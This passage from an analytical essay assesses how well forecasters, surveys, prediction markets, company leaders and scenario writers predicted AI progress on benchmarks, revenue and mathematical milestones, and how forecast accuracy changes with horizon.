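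Forecasters disagreed partly about what the question required. LEAP's criteria require an AI contribution that was "likely not producible without AI", which is more than help with calculations or a literature search. Optimists tended to count any AI contribution that meaningfully sped up joint work, while sceptics read the phrase more strictly. Many sceptics also pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and argued that this made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became.

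OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, about a year after the survey. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a case in which a spiralling vortex stretches until the equations break down. TechSpot reports that a system of up to 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and produced a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This was more than minor assistance. If the question is about solving a problem, the 2027 forecast has already come true, but if it is about winning the prize, the two-year wait rules out a yes before late 2028. Low forecasts from people who assumed the second meaning may therefore be poor evidence of what they expected from AI.

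Hassabis's timetable was about two months too short, and another company reached the milestone first. His statement was still a much better guide than the historical rate, and the panellists who dismissed it as corporate promotion ignored useful information.

Metaculus's forecasters were in much the same position as the panel. In November 2025, their median date for the next Millennium solution by anyone was September 2031, with a 25% chance by October 2028. If that 25% is spread evenly over time, the chance of a solution by September 2026 was about 8%. The 2031 and 2028 dates appear on the page of isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), where forecasters also gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem. Their forecast of when a solution would come was further off than their forecast of who would find it.

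One Metaculus forecast of a date moved away from the truth as the event approached. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required an AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. In about January 2025, forecasters gave this a 39% chance of happening before 2030. Some months later, they gave it 26.5%. There were 14 forecasters at the first date and 17 at the second, so a few new arrivals could account for the change.

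An earlier forecast by a larger group was more accurate. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by January 2025, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance. The question didn't require AI to be involved, and the forecasters may have been thinking mainly of human mathematicians, so their accuracy is poor evidence that they foresaw what AI would do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

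The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the best known of the remaining problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with an unreleased version of Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

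Days before the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Metaculus's central estimate was still 2035, about nine years too late (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*; Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July (Mowshowitz, 2026). A separate Metaculus question with 21 forecasters had given December 2059 a year earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

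Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. A median is also a poor guide to the near term. If the chance of a proof is the same every year, a median nine years away implies a 7% chance in the next twelve months, which makes the miss much less damning than the nine-year gap suggests.

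A few traders on Manifold had expected faster progress. In about February 2026, prices in the market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, which had only 16 traders, implied a 20% chance of a proof by people and AI together and 3% for AI alone. The market also required publication in a prestigious journal, so the chance of a proof appearing by then, published or not, must have been higher.

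Public evidence in the summer was mixed. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. That was fair as to the mathematics, but the attempt also showed that a leading company was working on the problem with unreleased models. Alpöge's timeline of the decisive advances begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November, so someone forecasting in September could not have known about the idea that started them.

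AI systems didn't necessarily forecast any better. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Its largest error was to ignore why someone might be asking, since a sudden question about an unlikely event is some evidence that the event has happened.

### What one surprise can show

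A single surprise can't show that a forecaster is bad, but a reader can calculate how much it should lower their confidence in the forecaster. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an expert is badly biased, so that events the expert puts at 10% happen 40% of the time. If such an event happens, the reader's estimate of the chance of bias should rise to 50%, because the event is four times as likely if the expert is biased than if the expert is not. If it doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 14%.

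The same event is stronger evidence of bias in someone who gave it a lower probability. With the superforecasters' 2.3% for olympiad gold, the reader's suspicion of bias in the same example would rise from 20% to 81%. This doesn't mean that the superforecasters were biased, since the 20% and the 40% are invented. But the difference between 2% and 10% is easy to overlook when both mean "probably not", and it greatly affects how strongly the event suggests bias once it happens.

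Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a similar calculation in advance. Yudkowsky's 16% forecast of a gold medal was twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's. If there was no gold medal, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. One commenter thought even a doubling was far too much, because each man had spent only a few hours on the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying the bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on their deeper disagreement about how AI would develop.

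Christiano expected a gold medal to teach him more about AI than about Yudkowsky. He wrote that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Both men had thought gold unlikely, so neither can claim to have predicted it.

Olympiad gold, Litt's concession, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis all came earlier than most forecasters expected, but these were not independent surprises, because they shared a cause, the rapid improvement of AI at mathematical reasoning. A forecaster might see a 20% chance of a "fast" world in which each of the four independently has a 50% chance, and believe that none will happen otherwise. Each then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of all four is 0.2 × 0.5⁴, or one in 80. If the four were fully independent, with the same 10% chance each, it would be one in 10,000.

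In this example, the forecaster should also raise the other three probabilities from 10% to 50% as soon as the first event happens. Staying at 10% would be a new mistake, because the forecaster would now have better evidence. The LEAP panel is a mild real example. Its experts answered a month after the olympiad golds, but their median forecast for 2027 was still about the historical rate.

The list of surprises is also selective, because milestones that AI hasn't reached attract less attention. Metaculus gave AI a 0.8% chance of solving a Millennium problem before July 2025, and AI didn't solve one. In the spring of 2026, traders in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* gave that outcome 3%. They were right too, but because a different company found the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is less likely than most milestones to have been selected in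 hindsight. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody picked it afterwards for being easy for machines.

Forecasters can also infer too much from a related success. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the Riemann proof, real-money traders had raised their estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. He thought 5% had been too low but called the new price an overreaction. The jump would be justified only if a Riemann proof in 2026 was at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in one where it isn't.

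## Predictions by companies, commentators and scenario writers

Executives, commentators and scenario writers choose what to predict and how precisely. They seldom give probabilities, so hardly any of their predictions can have a Brier score, and someone has to interpret the wording afterwards. This makes the evidence weaker than that from forecasting tournaments. It is still useful because many of these people overestimated progress, whereas most forecasters of benchmarks and mathematical milestones underestimated it.

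### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them a year later. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

The authors never edit a prediction after publishing it, and they give a one-line reason for every verdict. But they grade their own predictions, and their "partial" category is broad. It includes predictions that got the event right but its size wrong, predictions that got the trend right but the company wrong, and thresholds that AI or the market approached but didn't cross. The authors also list picking the wrong company as a common cause of misses, so the same error can earn half a point or nothing. In the latest round they recorded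 two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate for that year is between 20% and 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted.

The forecasters didn't estimate the probability of each prediction beforehand, so there is no baseline for judging whether 48% is a good score. They make the fair point that they mostly predict unlikely things, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be useless.

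The failed predictions were more often too early than wrong about the direction of change. The 2023 report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. This happened, but after the deadline. With half credit for partly correct predictions, those made through the 2024 report scored 75% on company behaviour, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, though the last two categories had only four predictions each. On yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and Manifold, people also overestimated how often striking events would happen by a deadline.

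### A yearly collection of predictions

*2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series on the forum LessWrong, grades twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and the other ten were false or probably false. Nine of those were overestimates. For example, one person predicted a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, but the best score was about 37%. Another thought that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, who said no single system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks on a list.

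The reviewer calls this a "convenience sample" and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. One forecaster pointed out in the comments on *2025 in AI predictions* that the reviewer had marked his prediction false even though it didn't expire until February 2026. The reviewer also marked false a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A single miss at 60% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution only about eight months after the deadline.

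The review also lists predictions due after 2025, some of which now look accurate or too cautious. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's 50% task length had passed eight hours by February, although its 80% task length was still well below that in May. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected task length to double about every 170 days (5.6 months), and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. A reviewer who graded only these two predictions would conclude that people underestimate AI.

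A collection of famous predictions has a worse version of the same selection problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven public predictions that it calls the "loudest". By September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one of those five had come true. That prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Christiano, Yudkowsky and the persuasion tournament's experts had all thought unlikely.

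### What company leaders said

The most disputed claim came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in March 2025, during the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. "I think we'll be there in three to six months", he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". That set a deadline of September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant, but added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

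The first claim was clearly wrong for the industry as a whole. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude cited surveys suggesting that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be several times higher for the claim to be true.

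Amodei has defended his prediction that AI would write 90% of code as a claim about Anthropic and some of its customers. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" there, then clarified that it held for many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew partly on private conversations with employees, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase) across the company, and at least 90% in a minority of teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, even single-use scripts, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way.

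Redwood Research expected the prediction to come true for Anthropic 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. In late January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code for more than two months. Cherny isn't a typical engineer, so his case doesn't establish a company-wide figure, but it does suggest that Amodei was wrong about his own company by months rather than years. Redwood Research also doubted that having AI write 90% of code would even double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

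Elon Musk's claims are harder to test. In 2024 he said that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". According to the LessWrong review, this was mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make the claim difficult to grade. In 2025 Musk predicted an AI "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". This prediction was more confident than the first, but it extended the deadline by a year, to the end of 2026.

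Companies have also underestimated progress. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its own system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, at least fifteen months earlier than it had forecast, though the company may have been thinking of laboratory science rather than mathematics.

### *AI 2027* against events

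The scenario *AI 2027* contains enough numbers and dates for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the nine months from April to December 2025 covered about six months of the story.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
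| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 0.65 depends on how one combines the results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages across categories because, according to a footnote, seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate. The plain average of the fifteen is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. One category, the extent to which AI speeds up software research, scored only 0.17. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Task length scores 1.04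 against a central run of the original model and 0.66 against the published curve, which contained an error.

An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was slightly more favorable. It put progress about one month behind the scenario in autumn 2025, or roughly 0.83 times the scenario's pace over six months.

The descriptive predictions are easier to meet than the numerical ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it "fairly accurate" that in 2025 AIs "function more like employees", because coding agents had become widespread and more autonomous. AI Forecast Ledger marked a similar prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a miss. Both verdicts are reasonable because neither prediction specifies how many agents there would be or how much work they would do.

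By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 0.7 and 0.9, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of the rise may come from changes to the list of predictions. The authors had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, on which AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. They had also dropped some computing predictions that were mostly on schedule, and dropping those would have lowered the average.

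The scenario's account of early 2026, which centred on the automation of coding, matched events well, but its account of the middle of the year did not. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects, and AI Futures Project found no sign of this, although the predicted six-month Chinese lag was close to the actual seven. Revenue was far higher than the scenario predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

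A pace below 1 did not surprise everyone involved, because the scenario described the path its authors thought most likely and their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, which scored everyone on the same questions, three named staff members from the organisation finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

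Their forecasts made after the scenario have erred in the other direction. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A company has one when it would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

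A larger surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. In that case, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, and the model's error would be much smaller.

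*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as open or too early to grade.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. That is up to three times as long, a large error for anyone who planned around the promise.

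The table compares three of Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 with those of other panellists. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results are his figures.

| Quantity | Other forecasters | Todd | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% (September) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% (end of 2025) |
| Combined AI company revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $131 to $151 billion (provisional) |

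The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% rather than 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro, but both figures are far above the forecasts. The revenue forecasts cover slightly different companies, since the superforecasters' figure is for OpenAI and Anthropic only. Todd also predicted a task length of 6 hours at 80% success and thought in October that this was on track. OpenAI's figure, estimated from METR's chart, is now roughly 11 hours, above his range of 5 to 9. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

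Todd is open about his own errors, but his method favours the conclusion that people underestimated the pace of progress. He judged year-end forecasts in October, when some had already proved too low but none could yet be shown to be too high. His revenue forecast, the one he thought might prove too high, has still not been officially resolved.

The choice of questions also affects how accurate the groups look. Most of Todd's examples are benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, all of which moved quickly. He and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that they were right. Including more questions of that kind would have made the groups look less mistaken. Company leaders are also hard to place in the same ranking, because chief executives are not one of LEAP's groups and their public remarks are about different questions. The claim that leaders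 were the closest of all is therefore much less certain than the finding that superforecasters trailed the experts on AI benchmarks. The persuasion tournament showed the same gap between superforecasters and experts when both groups answered the same questions.

### How progress can look both overhyped and underestimated

Forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium problem erred in both directions. The commentator who gave a 60% chance of a solution in 2025 was too early. According to Todd, the median answer from researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was about 2054, some 28 years too late. At the end of 2025, a reviewer could mark only the commentator's forecast wrong, because the researchers' date was still decades away. Their error became clear only once OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes.

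The same thing happens with any milestone. AI systems reached many in 2026, so a reviewer writing that autumn would find more underestimates than one writing in January, even if both covered the same people's predictions.

Measured accuracy also depends on whose predictions are counted. LEAP asks every panellist the same questions, so its median includes people who expect little to change. People who expect little to change over the next six months rarely announce it, and a reviewer is unlikely to collect the prediction when they do. The LessWrong review therefore draws mostly on optimists, who can overestimate the pace of progress even while the typical forecaster underestimates it.

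Subject matter explains only part of the disagreement. Predictions about replacing workers were much too fast, and most of LEAP's benchmark forecasts were too slow. But the failed prediction for Humanity's Last Exam was also about a benchmark, and forecasters underestimated revenue, even though it depends on what customers will pay for.

One commenter on the LessWrong review suggested collecting every testable prediction by about 100 prominent people and grading them automatically. This would stop reviewers from picking the memorable predictions, though the 100 people would still choose which predictions to make in public.

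## How accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens

How far ahead people can usefully forecast AI progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. Hypermind's crowd forecasts for the MATH benchmark were still more accurate than a no-change forecast nearly four years ahead. The Metaculus community's forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were hardly more accurate than a constant 50% forecast six months before the questions resolved. There is little evidence that forecasters reliably beat trend extrapolation at any horizon.

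Most of what researchers know about the effect of the horizon comes from forecasts about world politics, some of which looked 25 years ahead.

### World politics, from days to decades

The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, competed in the forecasting tournaments that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Most of its horizons were short. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used only questions that stayed open for 180 days or less, and plotted accuracy over the last 60 days before resolution. Superforecasters were the most accurate group by a wide margin. Training in probability and working in teams both helped the other forecasters.

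An unpublished report from the project covers longer horizons. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review written for Open Philanthropy, reproduces the report's chart of accuracy up to about 375 days before questions closed. The chart measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. At 375 days, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above it and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

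Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, found a similar gap at Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project. He compared forecasts that superforecasters and members of the public made on the same days about the same 108 questions. The public's average error 30 days before resolution was larger than the superforecasters' average error at any point up to 300 days before. One reason for the gap is that members of the public disagreed more with one another. Their forecasts for the same question on the same day had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for superforecasters, and this scatter adds error at every horizon.

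Good Judgment Inc sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this result. The average question stayed open for only 214 days, so the 300-day scores come from a smaller and different set of questions than the 30-day scores.

In the LessWrong discussion of *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a former prediction-market trader objected that charts of accuracy against horizon reflect the questions more than the forecasters. Asking whether the sun will still exist would give a high, flat line, and asking about coin tosses would give a low, flat one. Another reader pointed out that "Will it happen by this date?" questions get easier as the deadline approaches, even if the forecaster learns nothing about the causes. Many AI questions take this form. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each week, the right forecast fifty weeks before the deadline is 64%, with an expected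 Brier score of 0.23. If the event hasn't happened with ten weeks left, the right forecast is 18% and the expected score improves to 0.15, even though the forecaster is no better at predicting whether it will happen in the next week.

The idea that experts can't forecast more than a few years ahead usually comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of the experts he studied had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller difference in accuracy than he had expected between short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five). Hardly any ten-year forecasts had resolved by the time the book came out.

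Some of Tetlock's forecasters had also answered questions with much longer horizons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Their follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), gives these AUC values:

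| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons forecast almost as accurately when the horizon was twenty years longer, but accuracy on borders fell a good deal. According to the commentary, this is because nuclear programmes depend on a few well-understood conditions, such as technology, money and outside pressure, while the causes of border changes vary from case to case. On this view, accuracy depends more on how regular the causes are than on the length of the horizon.

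The nuclear result is less impressive than an AUC of 0.97 sounds. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons. AUC also measures only how well forecasters ranked the countries, so halving every probability would have left it unchanged. The specialists gave Iran an average chance of 52%, but this barely lowered their AUC because they gave those three countries between 71% and 75%.

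Long horizons also require forecasters to combine yearly probabilities correctly. If an event has a probability f in each year, its probability over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, assuming the years are independent. A 10% annual chance becomes 41% over five years. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts, averaging the yearly probabilities (10% here) and summing them (50%). Someone who judges each year perfectly can still be far off about the whole period, and the error from averaging grows with the horizon.

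Muehlhauser learned less than he had hoped from old forecasts made ten or more years ahead, because few of them were usable. Many were too vague to judge, like a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and even for the best-known exercises he found no sign that anyone involved had checked the results. He usually couldn't compare the forecasts with a baseline either, so he couldn't tell difficult ones from easy ones.

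### Forecasting websites

PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists write and settle their own questions, has a larger record of forecasts made more than a year ahead. Dillon analysed 47,548 of its forecasts in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | What a stated 50% was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 45% |
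| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 35% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 36% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 32% |

Scores improved as the horizon lengthened, but the expected score improved by almost the same amount, and the gap between the two stayed between 0.022 and 0.024. People gave more extreme probabilities on questions with longer horizons, probably because the answers were more obvious, so the better scores don't mean that the distant future is easier to predict.

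The last column corrects the stated probabilities using straight lines that Dillon fitted to half of the data. The fit was rough, but it shows that forecasters overestimated the chance of a yes more at longer horizons. He suspects that people are reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible-sounding event when it has years to happen.

Metaculus forecasts became slightly less accurate as the horizon lengthened. Across 798 questions, the community's Brier score was 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead, then 0.167 and 0.169 for two longer ranges.

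niplav found almost no relationship on either site when comparing all forecasts at once. The correlation between horizon and error was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. On any single question, however, later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites.

niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guesses. For PredictionBook, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days, from the same forecasts. For Metaculus, the two curves gave 3.6 years and one day. When niplav fitted the first curve to each question separately and averaged the results, the answer was more than 10²⁰ years for both sites. The data evidently can't settle the question, and the choice of curve settles it instead.

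According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, only eight Metaculus questions could be scored five years before they resolved. The figures behind that post include a separate set for the "artificial intelligence" category. The table shows skill relative to a constant forecast of 50%.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Brier score | Skill | Metaculus Prediction Brier score | Skill |
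|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.21 | 0.128 | 0.49 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.18 | 0.142 | 0.43 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.04 | 0.119 | 0.52 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | −0.02 | 0.107 | 0.57 |

The community's forecasts lose their skill somewhere between six months and a year. The Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by their records, doesn't lose any. But each row covers a different set of questions, and 13 questions are too few to show that the weighted forecast was really better at a year than at a month.

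Against a slightly harder baseline, the community's advantage ends at a shorter horizon. Always forecasting 36.5%, the category's overall share of yes answers, gives a score of 0.232. The community beat that score a month ahead but not six months ahead. This comparison is rough, since the share of yes answers may differ among questions that were open for longer.

### AI forecasts in order of horizon

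For benchmarks, the table gives the predicted gain divided by the actual gain, so 1 is exactly right. This ratio allows a rough comparison across tournaments, surveys and panels. Where the final result is still unknown, the table gives the limits that results so far place on the ratio. For METR task length, gains are measured in doublings. MMLU in 2022 has a range because there are two published figures for the starting score, 44% and just under 50%.

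| Horizon | Forecast | Months ahead | Predicted share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 3 to 5 | 5.2 |
| 6 to 12 months | LEAP experts: METR task length (80% success), 2026 | 8 | At most 0.41 |
| | Hypermind: MATH, 2022 | 10 | 0.13 |
| | Hypermind: MMLU, 2022 | 10 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| | Hypermind: MMLU, 2023 | 11 | 0.26 |
| | Cotra: METR task length (50% success), 2026 | 11 | At most 0.75 |
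| | AI Digest survey: Cybench, 2025 | 11 to 13 | 0.57 |
| | AI Digest survey: OSWorld, 2025 | 11 to 13 | 0.74 |
| | AI Digest survey: RE-Bench, 2025 | 11 to 13 | 0.94 |
| | AI Digest survey: FrontierMath, 2025 | 11 to 13 | 0.98 |
| | AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 11 to 13 | 1.27 |
| 12 to 24 months | LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 12 to 13 | At most 0.28 |
| | Hypermind: MATH, 2023 | 22 | 0.22 |
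| | Persuasion tournament experts: MATH, 2024 | About 24 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Over 24 months | Hypermind: MATH, 2024 | 34 | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| | Hypermind: MATH, 2025 | 46 | 0.48 to 0.72 |

The 2023 results come from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), and the survey results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025), so it falls on the boundary between two bands.

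The table can't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the year, the benchmark and the forecasters change along with it. Hypermind's crowd made its forecasts before ChatGPT, while AI Digest's respondents were enthusiasts who had watched two years of rapid progress. At horizons of 10 to 13 months, forecasts predicted between 13% and 127% of the gain. Even the same respondents, answering at the same time, predicted 57% of the gain on Cybench and 127% on SWE-bench Verified. Prieto tested Metaculus forecasts for an effect of the horizon and found none, but his estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

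There is especially little evidence on forecasts made less than six months ahead. The share of 5.2 for *AI 2027* looks very bad because the actual gain was so small. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points from a starting score that Lifland and Kokotajlo give as 72%, but the record rose by only 2.5. That 10.5-point miss was about half the survey's 20-point miss on Cybench. Another short-range forecast was much more accurate. In August 2025, 13 forecasters on Metaculus came within 2% of the AI companies' combined revenue at the end of the year.

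Hypermind's four MATH forecasts offer the cleanest comparison, since the same crowd made them at the same time about the same benchmark. The predicted share rises with the horizon, from 0.13 at ten months to at least 0.48 at nearly four years, whereas it would fall if forecasts simply got worse with distance. The crowd expected steady progress, but most of the first two years' gain came in a single jump on the day the first question resolved, which made the first forecast look very poor. For 2025 the crowd had forecast a score of 52%, and the actual score couldn't exceed 100%, which limited how far short that forecast could fall.

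Some long-range forecasts barely beat a simple baseline. Nearly seven years after AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the researchers' forecasts had a skill score of about 0.03 relative to a baseline that gave every task the same probability.

Even the year-ahead forecasts don't consistently beat trend extrapolation. On OSWorld, AI Digest's respondents had a skill of 0.57 against a linear trend, but −2.5 against an exponential trend that continues the score's recent doubling rate. On revenue, they did clearly worse than an extrapolation of each company's growth rate, with a skill of −1.4.

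### An illustrative model of how errors grow

A simple model shows why skill over a no-change forecast can first rise and then fall as the horizon lengthens. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Take a quantity that grows exponentially, such as METR task length, and measure it in doublings. The forecaster expects it to grow at a rate g, so the forecast for horizon h is growth of gh. Three things can make this forecast wrong:

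- The forecaster may misjudge the current rate, typically by s. This error accumulates in a straight line, so its variance is s²h².
- Sudden jumps, like Minerva's on MATH, move the quantity up or down at random. Their variance grows in proportion to time, as j²h.
- The rate itself may drift after the forecast, as METR's doubling time has. Small changes in the rate then have time to build up, which gives a variance of qh³/3.

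If the three errors are independent and average out to zero, the forecaster's expected squared error is

V = s²h² + j²h + qh³/3

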